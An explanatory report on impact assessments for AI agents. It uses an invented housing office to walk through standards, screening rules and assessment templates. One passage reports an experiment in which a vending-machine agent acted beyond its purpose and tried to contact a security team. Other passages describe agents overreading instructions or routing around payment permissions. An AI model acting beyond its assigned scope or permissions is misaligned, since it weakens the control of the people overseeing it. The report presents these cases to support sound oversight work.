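# Impact assessments for AI agents: effects on individuals, organisations and society

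## What an AI impact assessment is and why agents change it

An AI impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying, rating and addressing the effects of an AI system on people, organisations and society. An organisation carries one out before it deploys a system and revisits it while the system is running. The written result describes what the system does, whom it may help or harm and how seriously, what the organisation will do about the harm, and who approved the system's use. Much of the practice developed around systems that produce output for a person to read, such as a credit score or a ranking of job candidates. An AI agent can also act through other software, for example by sending an email, changing a record or making a payment.

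Suppose a city housing office receives 12,000 applications for rent assistance a year and wants an agent to handle them. (The office, its agent and all figures about them are invented.) The office's managers will want to know whether the agent works and what it costs. For an impact assessment, they also have to consider the tenant whose application the agent misreads, the landlord waiting for the payment, and the caseworkers who have to correct the file. The assessment should also include benefits, such as a faster reply that may keep a tenant from falling behind on the rent.

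### How it differs from other reviews

Organisations examine AI systems in several other ways, and the findings overlap with those of an impact assessment. An ordinary risk assessment starts from the organisation's own losses, which for the housing office would include overspending, lawsuits and bad press. If the agent wrongly refuses a tenant who never complains, the office loses nothing, so the refusal would hardly appear in a risk assessment, but it would be one of the main entries in an impact assessment.

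A security review looks for ways an attacker or a careless user could reach data or take control of the system. Agents badly need one. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) lists malicious inputs, excessive permissions and unintended data sharing among their weak points. But an agent can still misjudge every applicant with irregular earnings even if nobody has attacked it.

A model evaluation measures how well the underlying model performs on set tasks. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) point out in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* that public benchmarks test a model inside fixed test software, whereas a company buys a whole product, with memory, tools and controls that affect the results. Vendor demonstrations are a poor substitute. At a global bank, a panel watched live demonstrations of ten agent platforms and scored each on nine capabilities.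 Scores on eight of the nine had rank correlations of at least 0.93 with the total, although capabilities such as memory and support for open protocols have little to do with each other. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which the panel largely scored its general impression each time. Buyers can't count on published safety tests either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four.

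An audit compares a system, or how an organisation handles it, with criteria set in advance. An auditor might check whether the housing office did its impact assessment properly, but the office still has to do the assessment.

### From environmental statements to ISO/IEC 42005

Impact assessments are older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead with it. Governments later introduced privacy impact assessments for collections of personal data. In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for departments that automate administrative decisions. techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, also counts business, finance, human rights and security assessments as related types.

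In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a common outline for AI impact assessments, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005). It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems, but it creates no legal duty. Duties come from legislation and government policy. For example, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says that the country's government agencies must have an impact assessment requirement in place for certain AI uses by 15 December 2026.

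ISO and IEC sell the full text, which is 39 pages long (IEC, 2025), but the table of contents is public. After clauses on documenting the process and connecting it with the organisation's other procedures, it lists the steps in the order below. The right-hand column shows what each step could mean for the invented housing office.

| Step in ISO/IEC 42005 | What the housing office might do (invented) |
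|---|---|
| Timing (5.4) | Assess before signing the contract, and again before launch |
| Scope (5.5) | Decide whether to cover the agent alone or also the payment system it uses |
| Responsibilities (5.6) | Name one manager as owner, and bring in caseworkers, lawyers and IT staff |
| Thresholds (5.7) | Agree in advance that a mistake leading to eviction counts as severe |
| Performing (5.8) | Follow sample applications from start to finish and talk to tenants |
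| Analysing (5.9) | Compare the effects found with the thresholds |
| Recording and reporting (5.10) | Write up the findings for management and, where suitable, the public |
| Approval (5.11) | Have a director accept, restrict or reject the plan |
| Monitoring and review (5.12) | Check complaints and corrections, and reopen the assessment when needed |

It makes sense to set thresholds before the assessment begins, because a team that decides what counts as serious after seeing the results will be tempted to set the threshold just above them.

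The final draft of the standard, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, gives more detail on the early steps, though the published wording may differ. It suggests that an organisation can use a shorter assessment to find out whether a system is high-risk and needs the full one. It also raises the question of whether several interconnected AI systems should share a single assessment, which matters for an agent that hands work to other agents. It includes labour representatives in its list of people to consult. The draft treats impact assessment as separate from organisational risk assessment and recommends that organisations document how they connect the two.

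Another clause covers the contents of the written assessment: the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the setting in which it will operate, the people with an interest in it, the benefits and harms, foreseeable failures and misuse, and the measures in response. None of the headings mentions agents, tools or permissions, so an assessor has to fit them under broader ones, such as "AI system functionalities and capabilities". Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, warns more generally that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls during operation.

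### What an agent is

Definitions of an AI agent vary. The bank in the study by Ali and colleagues counts a system as an agent only if it works out and carries out a series of actions by itself and those actions change the state of other systems. Staufer and colleagues use a narrower definition for their index, which covers only general-purpose products able to make at least three tool calls without help. The index would exclude the rent-assistance agent, but that makes no difference to a tenant affected by it. An impact assessment therefore needs a wider definition, in which an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. As Staufer and colleagues note, words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intentions.

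A tool is a software function that the agent can call, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. A permission is what the agent is technically able and allowed to read, change or spend. For example, an agent with a database tool may have permission to read files but not to alter them. A run is the sequence of steps from receiving a task to finishing it. For the housing office, one run might cover a single application from arrival to payment.

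The provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Here the housing office is the deployer and its software supplier is the provider. The EU AI Act also uses these terms, but their meanings vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for a company in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a model for a particular use, and calls the organisation at the end of the chain the "user". Affected persons are all those whose interests the agent's actions affect, including a tenant's partner and landlord, whether or not they use the agent or know about it.

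Products sold as agents also differ in how much freedom the software has. In a workflow, the developers fix the order of steps in advance and the model carries out only some of them. In a fully agentic system, the model also decides the order. Most of the business deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were workflows with some agentic steps. An assessor therefore has to find out which steps are fixed, because the product's label does not show this.

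### What changes when a system acts

Suppose that the housing office had bought only a scoring model. The model reads an application and returns a score, and a caseworker decides what to do with it. An assessor can collect a few thousand scores, check them against correct decisions and compare groups of applicants. The assessor can also observe how caseworkers use the scores, which matters because caseworkers may start to follow them without thinking. Still, the model affects an applicant only through one score and one caseworker's decision.

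The agent does more in a single run. It fetches the applicant's income record, writes to the applicant about a missing document, calculates the assistance, updates the case file and pays the landlord. Suppose it fetches the record of another tenant with the same name. The calculation is correct for that tenant's income, so an assessor who grades only the final decision may see nothing wrong. But the applicant has received a letter containing a stranger's details, the landlord has been paid the wrong amount, and the case file contains an error that will carry over into next year's renewal.

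The first difference is that the agent changes things outside itself. A chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on its answer, as Staufer and colleagues observe, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Undoing the harm can also take more than correcting an answer, since the office can amend its case file but the applicant has already read the letter.

Errors also carry into later steps. Ali and colleagues describe an agent with standard equations from the study of sequential decisions, which in simplified form are:

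- action now = π(what the agent observes now, its memory now)
- memory next = μ(its memory now, what it observes now, its action now)
- state of the world next = T(state of the world now, its action now)

The symbols π, μ and T stand for the rules that produce each result; in the original, T gives probabilities rather than a single outcome. A mistaken action is an input to the second and third lines, so it can alter both the agent's memory and the outside records that the agent observes next. A scoring model that treats each application separately has no such loop.

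An agent's error rate over a whole run can be much higher than its error rate on single steps. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, a ten-step run is free of errors with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 12,000 runs a year, roughly 1,150 would contain at least one mistake. Real errors are rarely independent, and some are harmless or easy to catch, so these figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

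The steps an agent takes also vary. The user sets the goal, but the agent has what Reed and colleagues call "solution autonomy", meaning that it chooses the means and can revise them as new information arrives. Two similar applications may therefore lead to different searches, letters and delays. Koch adds that each step can look harmless even when the run as a whole is unacceptable. For example, it is reasonable to ask for one more document, but five such requests in a row may drive an eligible tenant to give up. An assessor who checks the letters one at a time will miss this, and can infer little about the next run from one successful test.

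Many agents keep a memory from one run to the next, which can carry an old mistake into a new case. This memory can also change the agent's behaviour during use, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". An assessment that was accurate at launch may therefore describe the agent less well some months later, even if nobody has changed the software.

Permissions are probably the difference over which a deployer has the most control. An administrator can give an agent access to the payment system in a minute. The model and its test scores stay the same, but a misreading that used to produce a bad draft can now lead the agent to send money. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent with permission to delete files reads too much into an instruction. Restricting permissions reduces the harm such mistakes can cause. The DTA advises agencies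 to list the tools each agent requires and give it access only to those. Koch makes the same point about a purchasing agent, where a rule that it may buy only from approved suppliers is far easier to enforce if it has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

In Koch's example, software can check before each purchase whether the supplier is on the list and whether the price exceeds €5,000, above which a person must approve the purchase. Whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly is too open a question for such a check, and Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review. Much of an impact assessment concerns open questions like this one.

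Agents also receive less human supervision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they operate between human checkpoints, so a fault can persist through many steps before anyone sees it. A caseworker who reviews each finished application would catch some of the housing agent's mistakes only after the letter had gone out.

### Individuals, the organisation and society

An assessor has to look for these effects on individuals, the organisation and society. The official scope of ISO/IEC 42005 covers individuals and societies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers organisations in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide to handling AI risks from design through to use. The framework includes impact assessment as a way to understand possible harms in a particular setting. It is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White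 House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so users should check which version they have.

NIST also defines some of the basic terms. *Framing Risk* (2023) describes risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Inherent risk is the level before an organisation adds new safeguards. Residual risk is the level that remains once those safeguards are in place, and is the risk that affected people face.

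At the individual level, the housing office would look at effects on tenants and their households, including people who never deal with the agent. At the organisational level, it would consider financial loss and changes to caseworkers' jobs. Caseworkers may spend less time on routine files and more on repairing unusual ones, and may lose practice in making the decisions. Effects on society include those on the local rental market and on public trust in the city. A benefit at one level can cause harm at another. If the agent closes incomplete applications after one reminder, the office clears its backlog, but some eligible tenants lose their assistance and other city services may have to deal with the evictions that follow.

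## Which agents need an assessment

An organisation with dozens of agents can't assess all of them in full, and for many a full assessment would waste time. It therefore needs to sort them first by asking a few short questions about each. This step, which practitioners call screening, determines whether each agent gets no assessment, a short one or a full one. Screening also has to establish whether the law requires an assessment.

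### The Australian Government's criteria

Australia's federal agencies screen from a published list. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, they must check every new use of AI against it during the design phase and document the result. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) sets out five criteria, and a use that meets any one of them is in scope:

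- Harm: the use, misuse or failure of the AI could do more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- Administrative decisions: the AI will materially influence official decisions that affect any of these.
- Public contact: members of the public may deal with the AI directly, or its output may affect them significantly, without human review.
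- Data: the design of the AI involves personal, sensitive or security classified information.
- Central direction: the Digital Transformation Agency has declared the use an elevated risk.

The harm criterion has a low threshold and covers misuse and failure, so a team can't pass the screen by describing only what happens when the agent works as intended. The data criterion probably brings in the most agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) reviews the common types of business agent and finds that most handle personal data such as names and the contents of emails. Even an agent that only arranges meetings would therefore be in scope.

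If every such agent needed a full assessment, agencies would have little time left for the dangerous ones. The Australian tool has a natural stopping point at its threshold outcome, which follows the opening parts on basic information, purpose and benefits, and inherent risk. The longer parts on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and how to contest a decision come after it. An organisation elsewhere could use the opening parts as its short assessment.

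The Digital Transformation Agency leaves out incidental uses, such as a grammar checker or an internet search with AI features. It advises extra care in employment, discretionary decisions, justice and democratic processes, law enforcement and border control, health, education and critical infrastructure, although such uses are not automatically high-risk. The exclusion for incidental uses needs care with agents, because a supplier can add an agent to office software that staff already have. A writing aid that nobody thought needed screening may then be able to send emails.

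### A screening procedure for agents

The procedure below builds on the Australian criteria. For agents, it adds a final question about what the agent can do, which determines whether the assessment is short or full.

1. What will the agent do, and with which tools and permissions? A few sentences are enough. If nobody can answer, the screening stops until the supplier does.
2. Does a law or binding policy require an assessment for this use? If so, the organisation carries out a full one in the form that the rule prescribes.
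3. Does the use meet any of the five criteria? If not, there is no assessment, but the organisation records the answers, the date and the name of the person who gave them.
4. Could the agent do serious harm before a person steps in? It might refuse, reduce or delay something people depend on, move large sums, reveal personal data to outsiders or change records that others rely on. If it could do any of these, the organisation carries out a full assessment. Otherwise a short one will do.

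Someone who is unsure of an answer should choose the one that leads to more scrutiny, since an unnecessary short assessment does far less harm than a missed full one. The person who wants the agent shouldn't make the final decision on whether to assess it. Under the Australian guidance, one officer completes the assessment and another approves it, and the same division makes sense for a decision not to assess at all.

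The housing office might get these results:

| Use at the housing office (invented) | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reorders printer paper within a small monthly budget | It meets none of the five criteria | No assessment |
| An agent finds meeting times in caseworkers' calendars | It uses personal data but can do little harm | Short |
| An agent drafts letters to tenants, which a caseworker edits and sends | It uses personal data but cannot send anything itself | Short |
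| The same agent also sends the letters | A wrong letter can reveal a tenant's data before anyone reads it | Full |
| The rent-assistance agent decides applications and pays landlords | It can refuse or delay money that keeps people housed | Full |

The two letter-writing agents differ by one permission, but a screening form that has a field only for the agent's purpose would describe both as "correspondence with tenants".

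### Duties in the European Union

EU law can require two separate impact assessments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which fewer organisations have to carry out.

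Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) when they deploy an AI system for a high-risk use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, education, employment, essential services and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It also covers critical infrastructure, but Article 27 exempts that use. Any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance, must also carry out an FRIA. Most private employers don't have to, so a retailer can use an agent to rank job applicants without an FRIA, even though the agent is a high-risk system.

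A provider can also conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system in a public EU database. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, points out in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers no longer have to publish their reasons there. A deployer should therefore ask the provider for these reasons.

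These high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union published a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public body that launches an agent in November 2027 may therefore have over two and a half years longer to comply than one that launches the same agent a month later. The delay does not affect the GDPR, which still requires DPIAs for some agents now.

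The amendments kept the FRIA, but where a DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant part of it. The European Union also told its AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, to design a questionnaire with room for such references. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire appeared as a draft on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. Liebermann (2026) reports in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a draft standard form for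 the DPIA in April 2026.

### Duties elsewhere

Outside the EU, many of the firmest duties apply to national governments' own use of AI:

| Rule | Who has to assess | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: government policy on responsible AI use | Federal agencies with an in-scope use | New uses by 15 December 2026, existing ones by 30 April 2027 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments whose systems make or support administrative decisions | Since April 2020 |
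| United States: White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Since April 2026 |
| California: privacy risk assessment rules | Larger businesses whose use of personal data carries significant risk | New activities since January 2026, existing ones by 31 December 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI, which must make an effort to assess | Since January 2026 |

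Under the Canadian directive, a department completes the questionnaire before launching a system that helps to make an administrative decision, and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. The directive has no equivalent of the Australian screen for low-risk uses.

California's rules reach further into the private sector than the others in the table. They cover automated decisions about housing, employment, education, health care and lending, but only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. A company whose staff properly review each of the agent's decisions would fall outside this part of the rules, although its use of sensitive data might still require an assessment. Companies therefore have a reason to overstate their human review, so a screener should check how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the result.

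The South Korean duty is the weakest, since a company only has to make an effort to carry out an assessment. But the law requires public bodies to give preference to products that have been assessed, which may matter more to a supplier than the duty itself.

### Colorado's repeal and the dispute over compulsory assessment

A 2024 Colorado law would have gone further than any of these American rules by requiring private deployers to carry out regular impact assessments of AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the assessment duty before any company had to comply with it.

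Critics of the duty complained about its cost and its vagueness. For example, a medium-sized landlord that buys a tenant-screening product but has no data scientists depends on the supplier for nearly everything it would write in the assessment, so it may pay a consultant to restate the supplier's marketing claims. Critics found the law vague because it applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and a company could not be sure in advance what a court would count as substantial.

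If the test for requiring an assessment is whether AI is a factor in a decision, agents make it even less clear when the test is met. An agent can wear an applicant down with repeated requests for documents without anyone having made a decision.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected that the repeal gives up a means of preventing harm. Without an assessment, the law can act only after someone has suffered harm and complained, and a rejected applicant who wins in court two years later still does not get the flat. Rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part, and they cannot see how it treated others. The landlord and the supplier hold the records that would show a pattern, but they may never examine them unless they have a duty to.

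There was a similar argument in the EU, where EDRi and its partners opposed the Omnibus because the delay leaves people without safeguards for longer and rewards providers for getting products onto the market before the deadline. They also fear that deployers will point to a DPIA and leave out the rest of the FRIA. They say most DPIAs in practice focus on data security, while an AI system can also harm people through its design or through automation itself. Supporters of the delay mainly argued that companies could not prepare without technical standards and official guidance. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also describes difficulties with standards as one of the causes of the delay.

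That argument is much stronger for providers than for deployers. A provider needs technical standards to show that its product is accurate and secure enough. In an FRIA, a deployer explains how it will use the system, whom the system may harm and what it will do about that harm. A housing office can do most of this without an engineering standard. The Colorado critics had a better case on vagueness, but a list of covered uses, like the one in Annex III, would have dealt with much of it. Short assessments would have reduced the cost. Both objections therefore support a narrower, clearer duty more than no duty at all.

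### Agents without a fixed purpose

A list of covered uses works less well for general-purpose agents. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works for a product that only ranks job applicants, but many agents are offered as general office assistants that will attempt whatever a user asks.

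Nannini and colleagues show that the rules an agent must meet depend heavily on its use. An agent that screens CVs falls under the full set of high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules, even though both may use the same language model and the same kind of tools. A provider selling a general-purpose agent cannot know how its customers will use it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider can either exclude sensitive uses such as employment and credit, both in the contract and by technical means, or design the product for the strictest rules that apply to any foreseeable use. A provider that does neither may become responsible for a high-risk system because of how a customer chooses to use the agent.

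An agent's purpose can also be a poor guide to what it will do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. When staff explained that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. No one would have expected that last step from the agent's purpose, which was to stock a vending machine at a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act assumes a system has clear limits at launch and fairly stable risks afterwards, and neither assumption holds well for agents.

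The practical danger for a deployer comes from Article 25 of the Act. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are far heavier than a deployer's. Under the text that the European Union adopted in 2026, the original provider must then help with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose agents have a strong reason to put this restriction in their terms. A customer who ignores it could take on a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

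A change in how an agent is used can create the need for an assessment, even if nobody buys or programs anything. Suppose a caseworker in a housing office asks a general-purpose AI assistant to sort the week's applications and set aside those that look ineligible. The assistant is now evaluating people's claims to a public benefit, and the office's managers may not know. Screening at purchase would have missed this, because the office bought the assistant to write letters and minutes.

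It is safer to screen each use, as the Australian policy does, and to check whether the supplier's terms permit it. The office also needs a way to notice new uses. It can tell staff which tasks require screening first, and it can block the general assistant's access to the case files. Blocking access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the rule.

### Screening the rent-assistance agent

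The rent-assistance agent has a fixed purpose, which makes it easier to classify. Suppose first that the city is in the EU. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and the introduction to the Act gives housing assistance as an example. The supplier probably cannot claim an exemption on the grounds that the agent only prepares files for caseworkers, because it also calculates the assistance and pays the landlord. The agent also evaluates each applicant's financial situation, which probably counts as profiling, and the Act does not allow the exemption for systems that profile people. The office is a public body, so it must carry out an FRIA. If the agent goes live before 2 December 2027, the office may be able to wait until August 2030, but it will almost certainly need a DPIA before the first application arrives.

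The agent meets four of the five Australian criteria, any one of which would put it in scope. A wrong refusal could lead to an eviction, and the agent's work determines an administrative decision. It also writes to applicants without a caseworker reading the letter first, and it uses their income records. The fifth criterion, central direction, does not apply. The agent is also in scope under the Canadian test, because it makes or supports an administrative decision about each applicant.

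Yet neither the Australian policy nor the Canadian directive would bind the office, since both cover only the national government. State, provincial or local rules might still apply. If none did, the city would not have to assess an agent that decides 12,000 applications a year, while a federal department would have to assess a much smaller system. The office should carry out the full assessment in any of these places, because a tenant can lose a flat through a misread payslip whichever level of government runs the agent.

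## Describing the agent and the people it affects

The housing office's full assessment starts with a description of its agent. Of the 12,000 applications the office receives each year, 7,200 are for $1,500 or less, and the agent decides these itself. Caseworkers decide the other 4,800 after reading the agent's recommendation. (These figures are invented, like the office itself.)

The description should let someone outside the project work out what the agent could do to a person if it went wrong. A supplier might describe an agent's work as "end-to-end case handling", but a reader couldn't tell from that phrase that the agent can refuse a tenant, or whether anyone would notice a wrong refusal.

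### What to record

The goal determines what counts as success. An agent that immediately refuses every doubtful application is doing well if the office has written the goal as "clear the backlog", but failing if the goal is "pay eligible tenants the right amount before they fall behind on the rent".

The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to describe the problem without mentioning AI, then list alternatives that don't use it, since these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. The housing office could shorten its form, hire caseworkers or program the eligibility rules into an ordinary calculator. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, says an agent suits a task if the organisation can state the goal and the limits but can't specify the steps in advance. By this test, an agent is unsuited to calculating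 the assistance, because the rules fix every step, but is probably suited to finding out why a self-employed applicant's bank statements don't match the tax return. The office could therefore use a calculator for the first task and an agent for the second, which would remove one source of error.

The list of tools and permissions should show what the agent can technically do, which may be more than anyone intends. IT staff should take it from the access settings, because the project plan may be out of date. The office also needs to check its legal powers. The Digital Transformation Agency points out that Australian agencies generally need express authority in legislation before they automate a decision made under an Act. A city's lawyers should check whether it needs similar authority to automate decisions on the 7,200 smaller requests.

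An agent can repeat a mistake quickly. A limit of $1,500 per application would not stop it from paying hundreds of landlords twice in one afternoon, so the office also needs a daily limit. The 7,200 requests could cost up to $10.8 million a year, or about $43,000 on an average working day. Neither spending limit protects tenants from wrong refusals. A tenant wrongly refused $900 can lose a flat, so the size of the request is a poor guide to the harm the agent can do by itself.

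The assessor should record what the agent keeps in memory between runs, for how long, and who can delete it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (June 2026) adds that agencies should have rules for memories that contradict each other. The description should also cover any notes the agent writes in the case file and reads again the next year. A supplier may truthfully say that such an agent has no long-term memory, but the notes affect the tenant just as long-term memory would.

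If the agent works with other agents, the description has to cover their permissions too. The World Economic Forum proposes that when agent A calls agent B, B may do only what both have permission to do:

permissions of B when A calls it = permissions of A ∩ permissions of B

Without this rule, an agent that can't make payments could get round the restriction by asking another agent to pay.

For each action, the office should also record whether anyone can undo it, how long that would take and what damage would remain. This record helps the office decide where a person should approve the agent's work, since approval matters most before an action that nobody can reverse. Each approval takes staff time, so the office can't require one before every step.

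Finally, the description names an accountable person, not just a department, because a tenant's complaint can circulate inside a department for weeks. That person needs the authority to stop the agent. In the addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency requires a human to be accountable even for decisions an agent makes over many steps.

The office's completed description might look like this:

| Field | The rent-assistance agent (invented) |
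|---|---|
| Goal | Pay eligible tenants the right amount before they fall behind on the rent |
| Non-AI alternatives | A shorter form and a calculator would handle simple cases, but staff would have to chase missing documents |
| Applications | 12,000 a year |
| Decisions | The agent decides 7,200 requests of up to $1,500; staff decide the other 4,800 on its recommendation |
| Tools and permissions | Read income and tenancy records, write to applicants, edit case files, pay landlords |
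| Spending limits | Without approval, $1,500 per application and $50,000 a day |
| Memory | Notes on each household, which the agent reads again at renewal |
| Other agents | None in the office, though some applicants use AI assistants to reply |
| Undoing an action | Case file: yes. Payment: only if the landlord returns the money. Letter: no. Refusal: on appeal, but perhaps too late to save the flat |
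| Human approval | Before a decision on any request above $1,500; none before letters or smaller decisions |
| Accountable person | The head of rent assistance, by name |

The last few rows show what the assessor should examine most closely. In 60% of cases, the agent can refuse a tenant and send the letter before a person has looked at the application.

### Three templates compared

The Australian addendum, the World Economic Forum's guide and Microsoft's open-source *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* all cover part of this description. The Forum's version is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the organisation completes for each use of an agent to record what the agent may do and who has agreed to it. The column for the addendum covers its first three statements, on governance, memory and design.

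| Item | Australian addendum | World Economic Forum profile | Microsoft template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes, with success criteria | Yes, with tasks the agent must not do | Yes |
| Non-AI alternatives | No | In the organisation's general policy, outside the profile | No |
| Tools and permissions | Yes, for each agent | Yes, with each action permitted, conditional or prohibited | Mainly through a separate policy file |
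| Spending limits | No | Yes | Only indirectly, through approval thresholds and computing budgets |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other agents | Yes, including outside ones | Yes, including limits on creating new ones | Only as a security risk |
| Undoing an action | Human intervention before irreversible actions | Recorded for each important action | Yes or no for each type of decision |
| Human approval | Yes | Yes, with a named approver | Yes, with a named approver |
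| Accountable person | Yes | Yes, with a separate owner for the risk | Yes |
| Affected people | No | Yes, briefly | Yes, including people affected indirectly |
| Consulting them | No | Staff only | No |

The general impact assessment tool gives Australian agencies some of the missing items, since it covers alternatives, affected people and consultation. The addendum requires some steps ("must"), such as restricting each agent's access, and recommends others ("should"), such as listing its tools. These priorities make little sense for an impact assessment, because nobody can judge whether an agent's access is too wide without a list of its tools.

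The Forum's profile is the most complete of the three on what the agent may do. It includes a register of actions with serious consequences, in which the organisation records why each action matters, whether it is reversible, who approves it and whom to alert. But the profile is mainly a tool for controlling delegation, so an organisation could complete it carefully and still learn little about tenants.

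Microsoft's form has fields that the Forum's profile lacks, including one for tests of unequal treatment and one for how to notify people after an incident. Microsoft also recommends storing the completed form next to the agent's policy file, which makes it easier to notice when the two no longer match. The reversibility field is weaker because it covers types of decision, such as a loan approval, and so might miss a letter that discloses a stranger's income. A simple "yes" in that field also doesn't show how long a correction takes.

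Microsoft's template was out of date on 1 June 2026. Colorado had repealed its AI Act 18 days earlier, but Microsoft still described the form as aligned with that law and used its definition of a consequential decision. Microsoft also gave the wrong bill number, SB 21-169. The repealed act was SB 24-205, according to the law firm Constangy in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Microsoft may have corrected the form since. A company that relied on the June version could prepare for a duty that no longer exists and miss the new law's rules on notice, record-keeping and human review, which generally apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. The old definition is still a useful list of sensitive areas, including housing and government services.

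### Model, agent, workflow or organisation

The office also has to choose whether to assess the language model, the agent, the whole workflow from application to payment, or all the agents the city uses.

Assessing the model makes it easier to find faults that could affect every product built on it. But a model has no permissions of its own, and the same model may draft letters in one product and pay landlords in another. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can falsely reassure buyers.

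An assessment of one agent covers its tools but can miss what happens between agents. The World Economic Forum notes that agents individually certified as safe can still break the organisation's rules in combination. If the office used one agent to send reminders after 15 days and another to close applications that had gone unanswered for 14, both would work as specified, but no applicant would get a reminder. An assessment of the agent alone also leaves out the caseworkers, who may approve the agent's recommendations without reading the file.

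An assessor who follows the whole workflow has a good chance of finding both problems. The Forum similarly treats agents that work together as one system and requires a separate profile for each workflow that uses the same agent. If the office ends its assessment at the decision, it leaves out the payment and any appeal. It is better to continue until the workflow no longer affects the applicant, even if another department runs the software for the later steps.

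A workflow assessment can still miss a weakness that several workflows share. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If the rent-assistance agent and an agent that handles free school meals used the same model, an update that made it worse at reading scanned payslips could lead both agents to wrongly refuse the same family in the same week, with each department seeing only its own error.

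To find such problems, the city needs an overview of all its agents. Microsoft lists keeping an inventory of agents and preventing "agent sprawl" among its governance challenges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reports that the company has also reorganised its internal standard around models, platform services and applications, instead of a single level. But an inventory doesn't describe individual people. It might show that the city has forty agents, three of them high-risk, but include nothing about a tenant with irregular earnings.

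For most deployers, the workflow is the best unit to assess. They can also keep a short register of each agent's model, tools and accountable person, so that they know which assessments to reopen when a shared model fails.

### What the provider can tell the deployer

Much of the description depends on information that only the provider has, and little of it is public. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of their 30 agents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents that automate business workflows, the type a housing office would be most likely to buy, had the largest gaps, with 69 of 104 entries empty, compared with 42 of 96 for chat-based agents.

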